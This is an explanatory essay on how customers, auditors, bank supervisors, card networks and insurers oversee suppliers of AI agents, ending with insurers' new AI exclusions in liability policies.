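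ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for a company's AI management system. A certification body checks whether the company has made someone responsible for its AI, assesses the risks, reviews what goes wrong and corrects it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit every year. Unlike SOC 2, the standard is specifically about AI, but it covers how the company organises itself, so a supplier could earn the certificate and still sell an agent that pays out on one in fifty false complaints.

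Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 requires the auditor to test how an agent behaves. The auditor doesn't have to send it a thousand invented disputes, hide instructions in a complaint, or see whether its decisions change after a model update. The supplier also chooses many of the controls that a SOC 2 auditor tests. If it lists a quarterly exercise in which staff try to trick the agent, the auditor can confirm that all four exercises took place, but the agent may have done badly in every one. (AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, does require tests of the agent itself.)

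American start-ups feel the demand for SOC 2. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, a compliance company, sent an LED truck around New York to warn founders that AI start-ups were losing deals because they lacked a SOC 2 report. Scytale sells help with SOC 2, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but it presumably wouldn't pay for the truck if customers had never asked founders for a report.

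### The contract

Once satisfied, the bank writes what it has learned into the contract. The terms below are invented, but the types of clause are common.

| Clause | What the bank might ask for | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Access to the agent's logs and permission to test it once a year | The bank never uses them |
| Incident notice | A call within 24 hours of any wrong refund above $5,000 | The supplier has to notice the error first |
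| Limits on authority | No refund above $500 without a bank employee's approval, and no new model without notice | The supplier changes the software and forgets the contract |
| Indemnity | The supplier repays losses that its agent causes, including cardholders' claims | The supplier can't afford to pay |
| Proof of insurance | $5 million of liability cover that includes the agent's actions | The policy has an exclusion the bank hasn't seen |
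| Termination | The right to leave immediately after a serious breach, taking all records | The bank has no replacement ready |

The indemnity often covers less than it appears to, because software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If a fault makes the agent refund $3 million of false disputes over a weekend, a cap of $400,000 leaves the bank with a $2.6 million loss. According to CSIS, AI vendors' liability caps across the industry push the remaining risk onto the firms that deploy AI, and from them onto consumers. The bank could negotiate a cap of $5 million, but a supplier with $1 million in assets could not pay that much without insurance.

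American suppliers usually prove they have insurance by providing a one-page certificate that lists the insurer, the policy numbers and the limits. The standard certificate gives the customer no rights under the policy. It also doesn't list the exclusions, so the bank should ask for the policy itself, or at least any wording that deals with AI. The bank should also require the supplier to keep the cover for a few years after the work ends, because many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is running.

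Customers then reassess their suppliers, often once a year for important ones. An agent also needs a new check whenever its model or permissions change. The bank can skip some of these checks by enforcing the $500 limit in its own payment system, much as a lender could with a borrower's account.

### Why customers might regulate well

A large customer checks many suppliers, so it can spread the cost of a good test. The bank could build one from 5,000 old disputes for which it knows the right outcome. If that costs $60,000 and six companies are bidding, the test costs $10,000 per bidder, and the bank can compare the results directly. It could reuse the test whenever the winner changed its model.

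The customer also knows what it will use the agent for. An insurer covering the supplier might know only that the agent "handles customer service". The bank knows that wrongly rejecting a dispute could break consumer law, and that if the agent accepted a particular story, fraudsters would learn this within days.

Finally, a customer can withdraw its business without proving a loss in court or waiting for a policy to expire. JPMorgan Chase has done something close to this. *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) reports that several of the bank's suppliers had security incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank cut some of the compromised ones off from its systems.

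Opet, the bank's chief information security officer, thought yearly compliance checks were not enough and wanted suppliers to show continuously that their controls work. He was particularly worried about software that connects directly to a customer's internal systems. An AI tool that organises calendars may need only read access to email, but an attacker who compromises the tool can then read confidential messages. Opet named AI agents among the services spreading this risk, and urged other customers to reject such connections until suppliers offer something safer.

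The letter sets no deadline or test for suppliers, so it is closer to an appeal than a rule. But it shows that a very large software buyer considers the usual evidence inadequate.

### Banks and their supervisors

Most customers can decide how carefully to check a supplier. Banks have less choice, because their supervisors hold them responsible for what suppliers do on their behalf. This makes banks the best place to look for customers acting as regulators.

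In the United States, the main document is guidance on third-party risk that the banking agencies issued in 2023. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, and suggests that banks consider nearly all the clauses in the table. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement. They consider the 2023 version "overly detailed" and want to move away from "process-driven approaches", according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would still be liable for their suppliers' actions in regulated banking. The proposal isn't final, and the agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026). Under the lighter guidance, a bank could spend less time on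 forms and more on testing agents, or it could reduce its checks overall.

The European Union has stricter rules. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for ending the contract. The firm can use certificates and auditors' reports as evidence, but for these functions it can't rely on them alone indefinitely. DORA has no special rules for AI agents, though a supplier that runs one for a financial firm would normally be providing a technology service under the act.

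In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, revised its guidance on model risk together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance covers quantitative models such as credit scores, including how to validate a model bought from a vendor. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and promises a request for information instead. A bank therefore won't find advice there on checking a vendor's agent, even one that acts on a credit score the guidance covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, even for the models it does cover.

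The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) filled part of this gap in November with a framework for examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, after an executive order.) The OCC suggests judging an agent by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The OCC includes vendor risk, along with testing and internal audit, under assurance, where examiners look for evidence that controls keep working.

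By that reasoning, the dispute agent deserves close attention because it moves money. The framework guides what examiners may ask, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it creates no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that in October three leading American regulators were asking banks more questions about whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. But the same regulators have made it harder for examiners to formally criticize a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to reverse this, fearing it will obstruct oversight of AI risks. A bank that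 gives a poor answer about its supplier's agent may therefore face few consequences for now.

### The card networks' security standard

Payment cards are the most developed example of business counterparties regulating security. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded a council to manage the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and testing security regularly. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

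The council writes the standard, but the networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. A shop's contract is with the bank that processes its card payments, and that bank has a contract with MasterCard. If the shop loses card data, MasterCard charges the bank, which then collects the money from the shop.

Hackers stole about 60,000 card numbers from customers of P.F. Chang's, an American restaurant chain. MasterCard charged the chain's payment processor about $1.9 million, mostly for fraudulent purchases, and the processor passed the bill on to the chain. The chain claimed the money from its cyber insurer, but in 2016 a federal court in Arizona ruled for the insurer, partly because the policy excluded liability that the chain had assumed by contract. The supplier of the dispute agent could similarly promise the bank an indemnity, show a valid insurance certificate, and then discover that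 its policy doesn't cover what it promised.

The card networks could make merchants go through the compliance process. In late 2006 Visa offered banks $20 million in rewards for getting merchants to comply, and threatened monthly fines for large merchants that didn't. By Visa's count, the share of the largest American merchants that had demonstrated compliance rose from about one in eight in early 2006 to about three in four at the end of 2007.

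Staying compliant was harder. Verizon, whose staff assess companies against the standard, found that 55.4% of the organisations in its 2016 data were still fully compliant at an interim check. By 2019 the share had fallen to 27.9%.

It is much less clear whether compliance prevents breaches. Verizon reported in 2015 that in ten years of cases its investigators had not found a single breached company that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. If compliance made no difference and around 30% of companies were compliant at any moment, about 30% of the breached ones should have been compliant too. But the investigators knew that a breach had happened and were looking for its cause, and with a standard this long they could nearly always find something wrong. Assessors who checked breached and unbreached companies without knowing which was which would have provided much better evidence.

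Certification does not guarantee security. The American retailer Target was certified in September 2013, according to its chief executive, and within about three months hackers had taken data on 40 million cards from its tills. They got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, so Target had also failed, as a customer, to contain the risk from a supplier.

The card networks have better evidence for a simpler rule about who pays for fraud. From October 2015, American merchants that couldn't read chip cards generally had to pay for counterfeit-card fraud that a chip would have stopped. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded. That is a large drop, although those merchants chose to upgrade and criminals moved some of their fraud online. A bank might likewise get more from making its supplier pay for every wrong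 refund, up to an amount the supplier can afford, than from asking it another fifty questions about governance.

The card industry's system of security rules, PCI DSS, would be difficult to copy for AI agents. Any shop that wanted to take the main cards had to accept roughly the same rules, whereas a supplier that dislikes one bank's terms can sell its agent to another bank. PCI DSS also protects only card data, which is much the same in every shop. An agent that refunds charges needs different limits from one that orders stock or screens job applicants.

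### Duplicated forms and weak bargaining power

Suppliers complain that every customer sends a different form requesting much the same information. If a supplier has 300 business customers and each form takes 12 hours a year, the forms take 3,600 hours, or about two people's full-time work, which could have gone into fixing the agent. Shared questionnaires and SOC 2 reports are meant to reduce this duplication, and DORA lets banks carry out joint audits. But a shared form can't cover the refund limits at one particular bank. A sensible customer would probably accept a shared report on ordinary security and keep its own questions, and its own test, for the agent.

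Weak bargaining power is a more serious problem. Small banks already have little leverage over core providers, the companies that run their main account systems. In September, regulators complained that these companies sometimes tell banks too little and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Even Opet concedes that customers have little choice but to depend on a few large software providers. A developer of leading AI models has so many business customers that it has no need to rewrite its contract for one small bank.

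But many suppliers of agents are much smaller companies that rent a model, and a $400,000 contract matters to them. The bank also needs nobody's permission to restrict what the agent does inside the bank's systems. It can't make the model developer explain a change in training, but it can rerun its 5,000 old disputes to see whether the results have changed.

Where banks have too little leverage over a large provider, a government can supervise it directly. DORA lets European authorities designate critical technology providers, inspect them, and fine those that refuse to cooperate. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

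### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The supplier chooses and pays its SOC 2 auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Weil has the same worry about paid verifiers of AI. Defenders of the system reply that accountants can lose their licences, that other firms review their work, and that a customer who relied on a false report might sue. These are real deterrents, but they depend on someone discovering that the auditor didn't do the testing.

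The best-known recent case concerns Delve, a start-up that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for one of its clients, writing as DeepDelver, accused it of faking compliance. DeepDelver wrote in *Delve* that a few hundred clients had received an email claiming that audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet were fraudulent. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations include writing the conclusions of Type II reports before the observation period had ended, and marking controls as effective without evidence that anyone had reviewed access or tested incident response.

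Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research, the company says it does not issue the reports and independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them. It also says that what critics called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the author had fabricated claims and taken data out of context. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways".

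No public evidence has settled who is right. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant and commentator Blake Oliver considers the allegations specific enough to take seriously but stresses that he has not verified them. He also complains that the profession has turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise. Delve's templates could be harmless if the auditors tested each client's controls. Two companies with the same software may honestly describe their password controls in the same words, but they are much less likely to have had the same test results.

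A bank can check some of this with little effort. It can confirm that the auditor is licensed, compare the date of the opinion with the end of the period, and read the section that describes each test and its result. If the supplier grew from 20 employees to 80 during the year and the report lists no new hires, the auditor probably didn't check.

Inc. reported that several of Delve's clients said they were moving to rival platforms. These clients included Lovable, whose AI builds software, and 11x, which sells AI agents for sales work. They left quickly, as customers can, but only after information came out through a leak and an anonymous post rather than through their own checks.

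## The case that these demands mostly produce paperwork

Whoever is right about Delve, its clients' customers had accepted reports that they couldn't easily check. Some scholars think private demands for safeguards usually end this way. Most of them study insurers, and the argument about AI comes mainly from *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do little for AI safety because insurers have had two decades to improve cybersecurity and, in their view, have mostly failed.

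### The hopes for cyber insurance

In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that every organisation would insure its network, and that insurers would give discounts for decisions such as replacing an insecure Windows system with a more secure version of Linux. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore quote him and examine how much of this came true.

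Demand for cyber insurance came largely from a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of residents' personal information. The state passed it after thieves took information about thousands of state employees from a California data centre. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, so companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. Because cyber insurance began as protection against lawsuits, lawyers had a large role in it from the start.

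In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials and businesses hoped that insurers would improve network security as they had improved fire safety, by rewarding building owners who installed sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts for them. They could also revise their requirements at each annual renewal, whereas a government regulation might take years to change.

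The market did grow, but in 2019 and 2020 a surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, caught insurers by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. They take the surge as a sign of how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing such attacks. That seems fair about prediction, but the surge is weaker evidence about prevention, because claims can rise when criminals attack more often, even if clients' defences are improving.

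### Why AI could go the same way

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will get enough good data about AI losses. Companies mostly kept cyber incidents quiet unless the law required them to report, and they have the same reasons to hide AI failures. A self-driving car crash is hard to hide, so insurers may learn to price that risk. But if an agent transfers money to the wrong account or orders supplies that nobody wanted, outsiders may never hear of it.

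The data also goes out of date quickly. Hackers changed their tactics as defences improved, and AI changes even when nobody is attacking it.

Insurers also struggle to tell which clients are careful. Cyber insurers came to rely on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff think that AI systems will be even harder to assess and that most insurers lack the expertise. An insurer could hire a technical firm to assess clients, as some cyber insurers have, but clients and their brokers tend to press for a quicker and less intrusive check.

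An insurer that can't tell careful clients from careless ones has to base premiums on something else, usually revenue and industry. This may keep the insurer profitable, but it gives clients no reason to pay for safeguards, as with the flat premium in the earlier worked example. Even when an insurer offers a discount for safeguards, it may be rewarding clients for ones they already had. Woods and Moore compare the claim that such discounts encourage safeguards to claiming that cinemas encourage people to go to university by selling cheap student tickets.

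An insurer that can't price a control could still insist on it, but Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers often don't know which controls to require. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of the companies surveyed had had a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. An insurer would probably be right to require access controls, but it couldn't tell how much they help without knowing how many of the other 87% also lacked them.

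The last part of the argument concerns accumulation risk. A fault in Windows or Amazon's cloud could affect clients in every country and industry at once, so cyber insurers limit how much cover they sell and exclude some catastrophes. Most companies that use AI depend on a few underlying models, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to be just as cautious about faults in those models. Insurers would then have the least influence over the largest losses, because they wouldn't cover them.

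### Loss prevention or damage control?

Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, had already argued more broadly in 2022 that enthusiasts credit insurers with reducing a problem that insurance itself creates. Suppose a group of uninsured firms has 100 accidents a year. The firms buy insurance, take less care and have 130. Their insurer then requires training, which brings accidents down to 110. The insurer can truthfully claim that its training prevented 20 accidents, but the firms still have 10 more than before they bought insurance.

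In this example, the net regulatory effect is negative. Trout accepts that this can happen, but expects insurers to do better where firms already have little reason to be careful. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers' safety measures almost always amount to damage control, and that insurers face serious obstacles to making clients safer than they would be without insurance.

Shauhin Talesh, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, studied the security services that insurers sell with cyber cover. In a 2018 article he described insurers as "compliance managers" for their clients, but according to Woods and Moore he thought it too early to say whether the services did any good overall. He is more critical in his 2025 book, *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, where he calls the services "largely symbolic" because they look legitimate to clients and the public but don't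 improve security. He argues that insurers and security companies have persuaded businesses that they need these tools, and that regulators and rating agencies now defer to insurers' practices without evidence that they work.

Talesh drew on interviews, observation and insurers' documents. These are good evidence of how insurers describe and sell their services, but weaker evidence that the services fail. Showing that would require comparing firms that used the services with similar firms that didn't.

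### The forensic reports that lawyers discourage

The critics' most specific evidence comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Its authors interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022 about what happens after a cyberattack. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), lists 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry among those interviewed.

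After a breach, a company with a cyber policy usually starts by calling its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The firm recommends investigators from a list the insurer has approved. It often hires them itself, because American law generally lets a client keep confidential its lawyer's advice and material the lawyer's side prepares for a lawsuit, and that protection may extend to investigators who work for the lawyer. But a 2020 ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One convinced many lawyers that they could no longer count on this protection, and they became much more careful about what investigators put in writing.

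Schwarcz and colleagues coded the answers of 23 lawyers in detail. None always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, the list could help someone sue after the next breach. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to describe a server as vulnerable.

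Insurers almost never receive the findings in writing, even though they pay for much of the work. They mostly accept this because they would have to pay if a report helped somebody win a lawsuit against their client. Some also fear losing business if they insist. So insurers don't collect the data the 2012 roundtable expected them to learn from. One underwriter said that after the ransomware losses of 2020, the company rebuilt its model from the underwriter's own understanding and "not from real data".

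Not everyone interviewed thought this did much harm. Many lawyers considered oral advice sufficient, and some said that written recommendations are often boilerplate or advertisements for the investigator's other services. One person from an insurer admitted that most insurers wouldn't know how to read a forensic report. Woods and colleagues also found that insurers' lists help firms with no plan by giving them quick access to experienced investigators, typically at a 30% discount. The interviews are good evidence of why many reports never get written, but they can't establish how common the practice is across the industry or whether it made breached companies less secure.

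Lawyers still have reason to be cautious. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *Privilege Under Pressure* in 2025 that some courts remained sceptical about keeping forensic reports confidential. In June 2026 the firm was still suggesting, in Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*, that companies hire investigators through their lawyers.

AI agents could make the problem worse, because much of the harm they cause may fall on outsiders who can sue. Suppose the agent at the firm with 4,000 flats emails tenants' bank details to a fraudster. An investigator finds that a manager was supposed to approve such messages, but nobody had switched that step on. If the lawyer keeps this finding out of writing, the insurer may pay the claim without learning the cause, and keep giving other clients a discount for an approval step that some of them haven't switched on either.

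The insurer could ask for the agent's logs instead, since a company generally can't make its existing business records confidential just by handing them to a lawyer. But the insurer would then have to work out for itself what went wrong.

### How paperwork does harm

Critics worry less about the time wasted on useless forms than about how the forms change what firms spend money on. Woods and Moore warn of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A firm may improve its security score and neglect the risk that the score is supposed to reflect. For example, if insurers scan its systems from outside, the firm may fix weaknesses that the scan can detect before a more dangerous one that it can't.

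A form can also shift power inside a firm. If it asks more about legal compliance than about technology, the legal department can use it to take money and responsibility from the IT department. Insurers may also be biased about which controls are good. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's and learned that some insurers recommended security companies to their clients in exchange for advice from those companies, and sometimes required clients to use their products.

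Human approval could easily become a control of this kind for AI agents. Suppose an insurer gives the flats firm a discount if a manager approves every payment. The firm handles 60,000 repair requests a year, or about 230 each working day. If each leads to a payment and the manager spends a minute on it, approvals take nearly four hours a day. After a few weeks the manager will probably click "approve" without reading. The firm can still show its insurer a record of 60,000 approvals, but it has spent half a manager's time on them. A cap on payments to new contractors would cost almost nothing and might stop more fraud, but the firm would get no discount for it if the insurer's form didn't include one.

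A certificate can also make the businesses that rely on it less careful. Suppose a bank lets most suppliers' agents refund up to $500 without approval, but raises the limit to $5,000 for suppliers with a certificate. The higher limit makes sense if certified agents make far fewer mistakes. But if they make just as many, the certificate has left the bank less safe, because it can now lose up to ten times as much on a single refund.

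Some paperwork is useful. For example, a firm that has to list its agents may discover one that nobody was supervising. Forms and certificates do harm mainly when they replace a better check or use up the money for one, and the theory can't predict how often that happens.

### The reply from supporters of AI insurance

Trout (2026) responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks the shortage of past losses matters less than it seems, because every new technology starts without any. Insurers of American nuclear plants had very little accident data in the 1970s, but they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. He argues that insurers should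 find it easier to get data on AI, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system, which nobody can do with a working reactor.

Testing answers part of the objection. An insurer that sends an agent 1,000 fake invoices doesn't need other firms' forensic reports to learn whether the agent will pay them. But it still needs claims data to know how often real fraudsters send such invoices and how much they usually steal. Nuclear insurers also had fairly few plants to inspect, while insurers of agents may have thousands of clients with different set-ups.

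Trout also thinks cyber insurers have started to overcome their difficulties by continuously scanning clients' systems and agreeing on certain controls that every client must have. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote three months earlier that many insurers still relied on questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. Both could be right, since an insurer can scan a client's systems and still rely on a questionnaire for everything the scan misses.

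The other part of the reply is that specialist insurers and mutuals behave differently from general insurers. For catastrophic risks, Trout suggests a legal mandate that favours a specialist or a mutual and bars pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive is unlikely to impose anything its owner dislikes.

Specialist staff would solve the problem of expertise, but they wouldn't stop clients from preferring an insurer that asks fewer questions. Some of that expertise also doesn't exist yet. In their opinion piece, Trout and colleagues conceded that nobody had sophisticated risk models for the most advanced AI systems. Their own company was trying to develop such models.

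The two sides agree on a good deal. Trout accepts that lawyers working under cyber policies sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings, and he thinks only a change in the law can fix this. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can spread the cost of many AI losses and price some of them well. Both sides want the law to make AI companies disclose more.

Trout's main disagreement with Schwarcz and Wolff is about liability. Trout wants strict liability for certain AI catastrophes. He cites as a precedent workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the 1910s to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, and he gives insurers' inspectors and engineers part of the credit. Machinery was improving in the same period, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. Schwarcz and Wolff think more liability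 would mostly bring in more insurers, who would help AI companies avoid lawsuits without making them much safer.

### What the critics would do instead

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report the harm their AI causes and to carry out audits and tests, without waiting to see whether insurers will impose these requirements. They see cybersecurity as a warning against waiting. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain cyber incidents to the government. It passed ten years after the roundtable and twenty years after California's breach law, and the reporting had still not begun in October 2025.

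They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. It makes large AI companies report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. It relies much less on liability than an earlier bill the governor had vetoed, and it caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But the act is aimed at large developers, so a firm like the one with 4,000 flats would not have to report anything its agent did.

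Governments can create pointless paperwork too. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators will have many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. Goodhart's law may also affect a test that every company must pass by law more than it affects one insurer's form. However, a government can force companies to disclose incidents they would rather hide, and a company can't escape a national law by switching to a less demanding insurer.

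Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise to address the missing forensic reports. The law would keep an investigator's work confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, so that investigators could write freely. In return, breached companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Woods and colleagues add that governments could pay for investigations, as the United States does after plane crashes.

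The proposals are about cyberattacks, but a similar rule could work for agents. After the leak of tenants' bank details, the flats firm might have to disclose what its agent was allowed to do and whether the approval step was switched on. The investigator's recommendations to the firm could stay private.

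## The view that insurers are regulating by refusing cover

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to cover many AI losses and ask for too little in return. CSIS worries about nearly the opposite, that insurers will stop covering AI before they have worked out what to ask for. CSIS argues that insurance is already the most important regulator of how American firms use AI, and that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal".

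### Silent coverage

A general liability policy covers the policyholder for injuring someone or damaging their property, apart from a list of exceptions. Most current policies have no exception for AI, so they probably cover injuries that an agent causes. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). CSIS cites an estimate from Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. CSIS also quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which concluded in February that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

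Policyholders can't fully rely on silent cover to protect them when someone makes a claim. CSIS cites a February ruling by a Delaware judge that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

Insurers had the same problem with hacking. About twenty years ago they realised that ordinary policies were covering data breaches that the premiums didn't account for, so they added exclusions and sold cyber policies separately. In July 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and phased the rule in from January 2020.

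### From the first filings to December 2026

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper the technology was too much of a "black box". AIG said it did not yet plan to use its exclusion.

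Other insurers soon had standard wording they could copy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most American general liability policies are based. ISO's three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. By CSIS's count, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year.

On 23 April The Information, a technology news site, reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of these requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

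Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found a much lower approval rate of just over 41% for the period up to 21 April. But it also found that regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of filings, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents. The two figures may be compatible if most of the other filings were still awaiting a decision. Regulators who objected gave reasons such as overly broad language and missing definitions of generative AI.

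Neither figure shows how many firms have lost cover. In some states, a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it in time, and insurers often file forms just to have them available. Insurance Business reported that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by the middle of 2026, but these appear to be filed forms, not clients' policies. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that in August no standard state-approved product replaced the lost cover.

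Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions specifically for agentic AI. In early December, Lyons described insurers as still deciding how much AI risk to keep and how much to exclude. Most of the legal and regulatory groundwork for withdrawing cover is therefore in place, but insurers may have barely begun to withdraw it. The coming renewals should show how many do.

### One incident under two exclusions

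Suppose a tenant emails the firm that manages 4,000 flats to report water dripping through a ceiling. The firm's AI agent books a plumber for the following week, but before the plumber comes, the ceiling falls and injures the tenant. The agent then emails the neighbours and wrongly blames the man upstairs for leaving his bath running. The injured tenant claims $300,000, the man upstairs claims $50,000 for libel, and the building's owner claims $150,000 from the firm for careless management.

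The narrowest of the three ISO forms, CG 40 48, removes only cover for "personal and advertising injury" from a general liability policy. That category includes libel and some invasions of privacy. The form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or code, which includes an agent that writes emails.

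Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies applies to claims connected with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The table assumes that no other exclusion applies.

| Claim | Policy that would normally pay | With ISO's narrow exclusion on the general liability policy | With Berkley's exclusion on the professional policy |
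|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's injury, $300,000 | General liability | Covered | Covered |
| Libel, $50,000 | General liability | Excluded | Covered |
| Careless management, $150,000 | Professional liability | Covered | Excluded |

A firm with both exclusions would still be covered for the injury, the largest of the three claims. It would lose that cover too if its general liability insurer chose the broadest ISO form, CG 40 47, which also excludes bodily injury and property damage. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed all three forms and noted that attaching any of them generally reduces cover.

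General liability insurance covers harm to other people, so it wouldn't have repaid the firm's own money if the agent had paid a fake plumber, with or without the ISO forms.

Berkley's wording goes further than ISO's. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which would probably include a spam filter. If a spam filter had delayed the tenant's email to a human employee by a week, Berkley's exclusion might still apply, but ISO's probably wouldn't. *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation to the London market by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, contains a very similar absolute exclusion that applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". Under that wording, the flats firm could lose its cover because of the plumber's scheduling software. An exclusion quoted in Dubose and Van Houten's *AI Exclusions in Insurance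 Policies* (2026) is limited to use "by the insured", but it applies to claims "in any way involving" that use.

CSIS is most concerned about the word "alleged", because a claimant's lawyer could remove the firm's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. This is a real flaw, but most claimants want the insurer to pay, so they would have good reason to leave AI out.

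Courts may have to decide what "arising out of" means in these exclusions. The flats firm would argue that an old pipe brought down the ceiling, and its insurer would argue that a plumber would have come in time if the agent had understood the email. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, explains that courts usually require only a loose causal connection, but that they also interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Crawford, who represents policyholders, adds that the new exclusions suggest the old policies did cover AI. In July there was no leading case on AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

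### The argument that uninsurable means prohibited

CSIS argues that, for many and perhaps most American businesses, an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited". They can't risk a large lawsuit without cover, and their customers often require them to have it. If insurers remove AI from standard policies, they could therefore restrict it more harshly than anything Congress has seriously considered, without any elected official deciding to restrict it.

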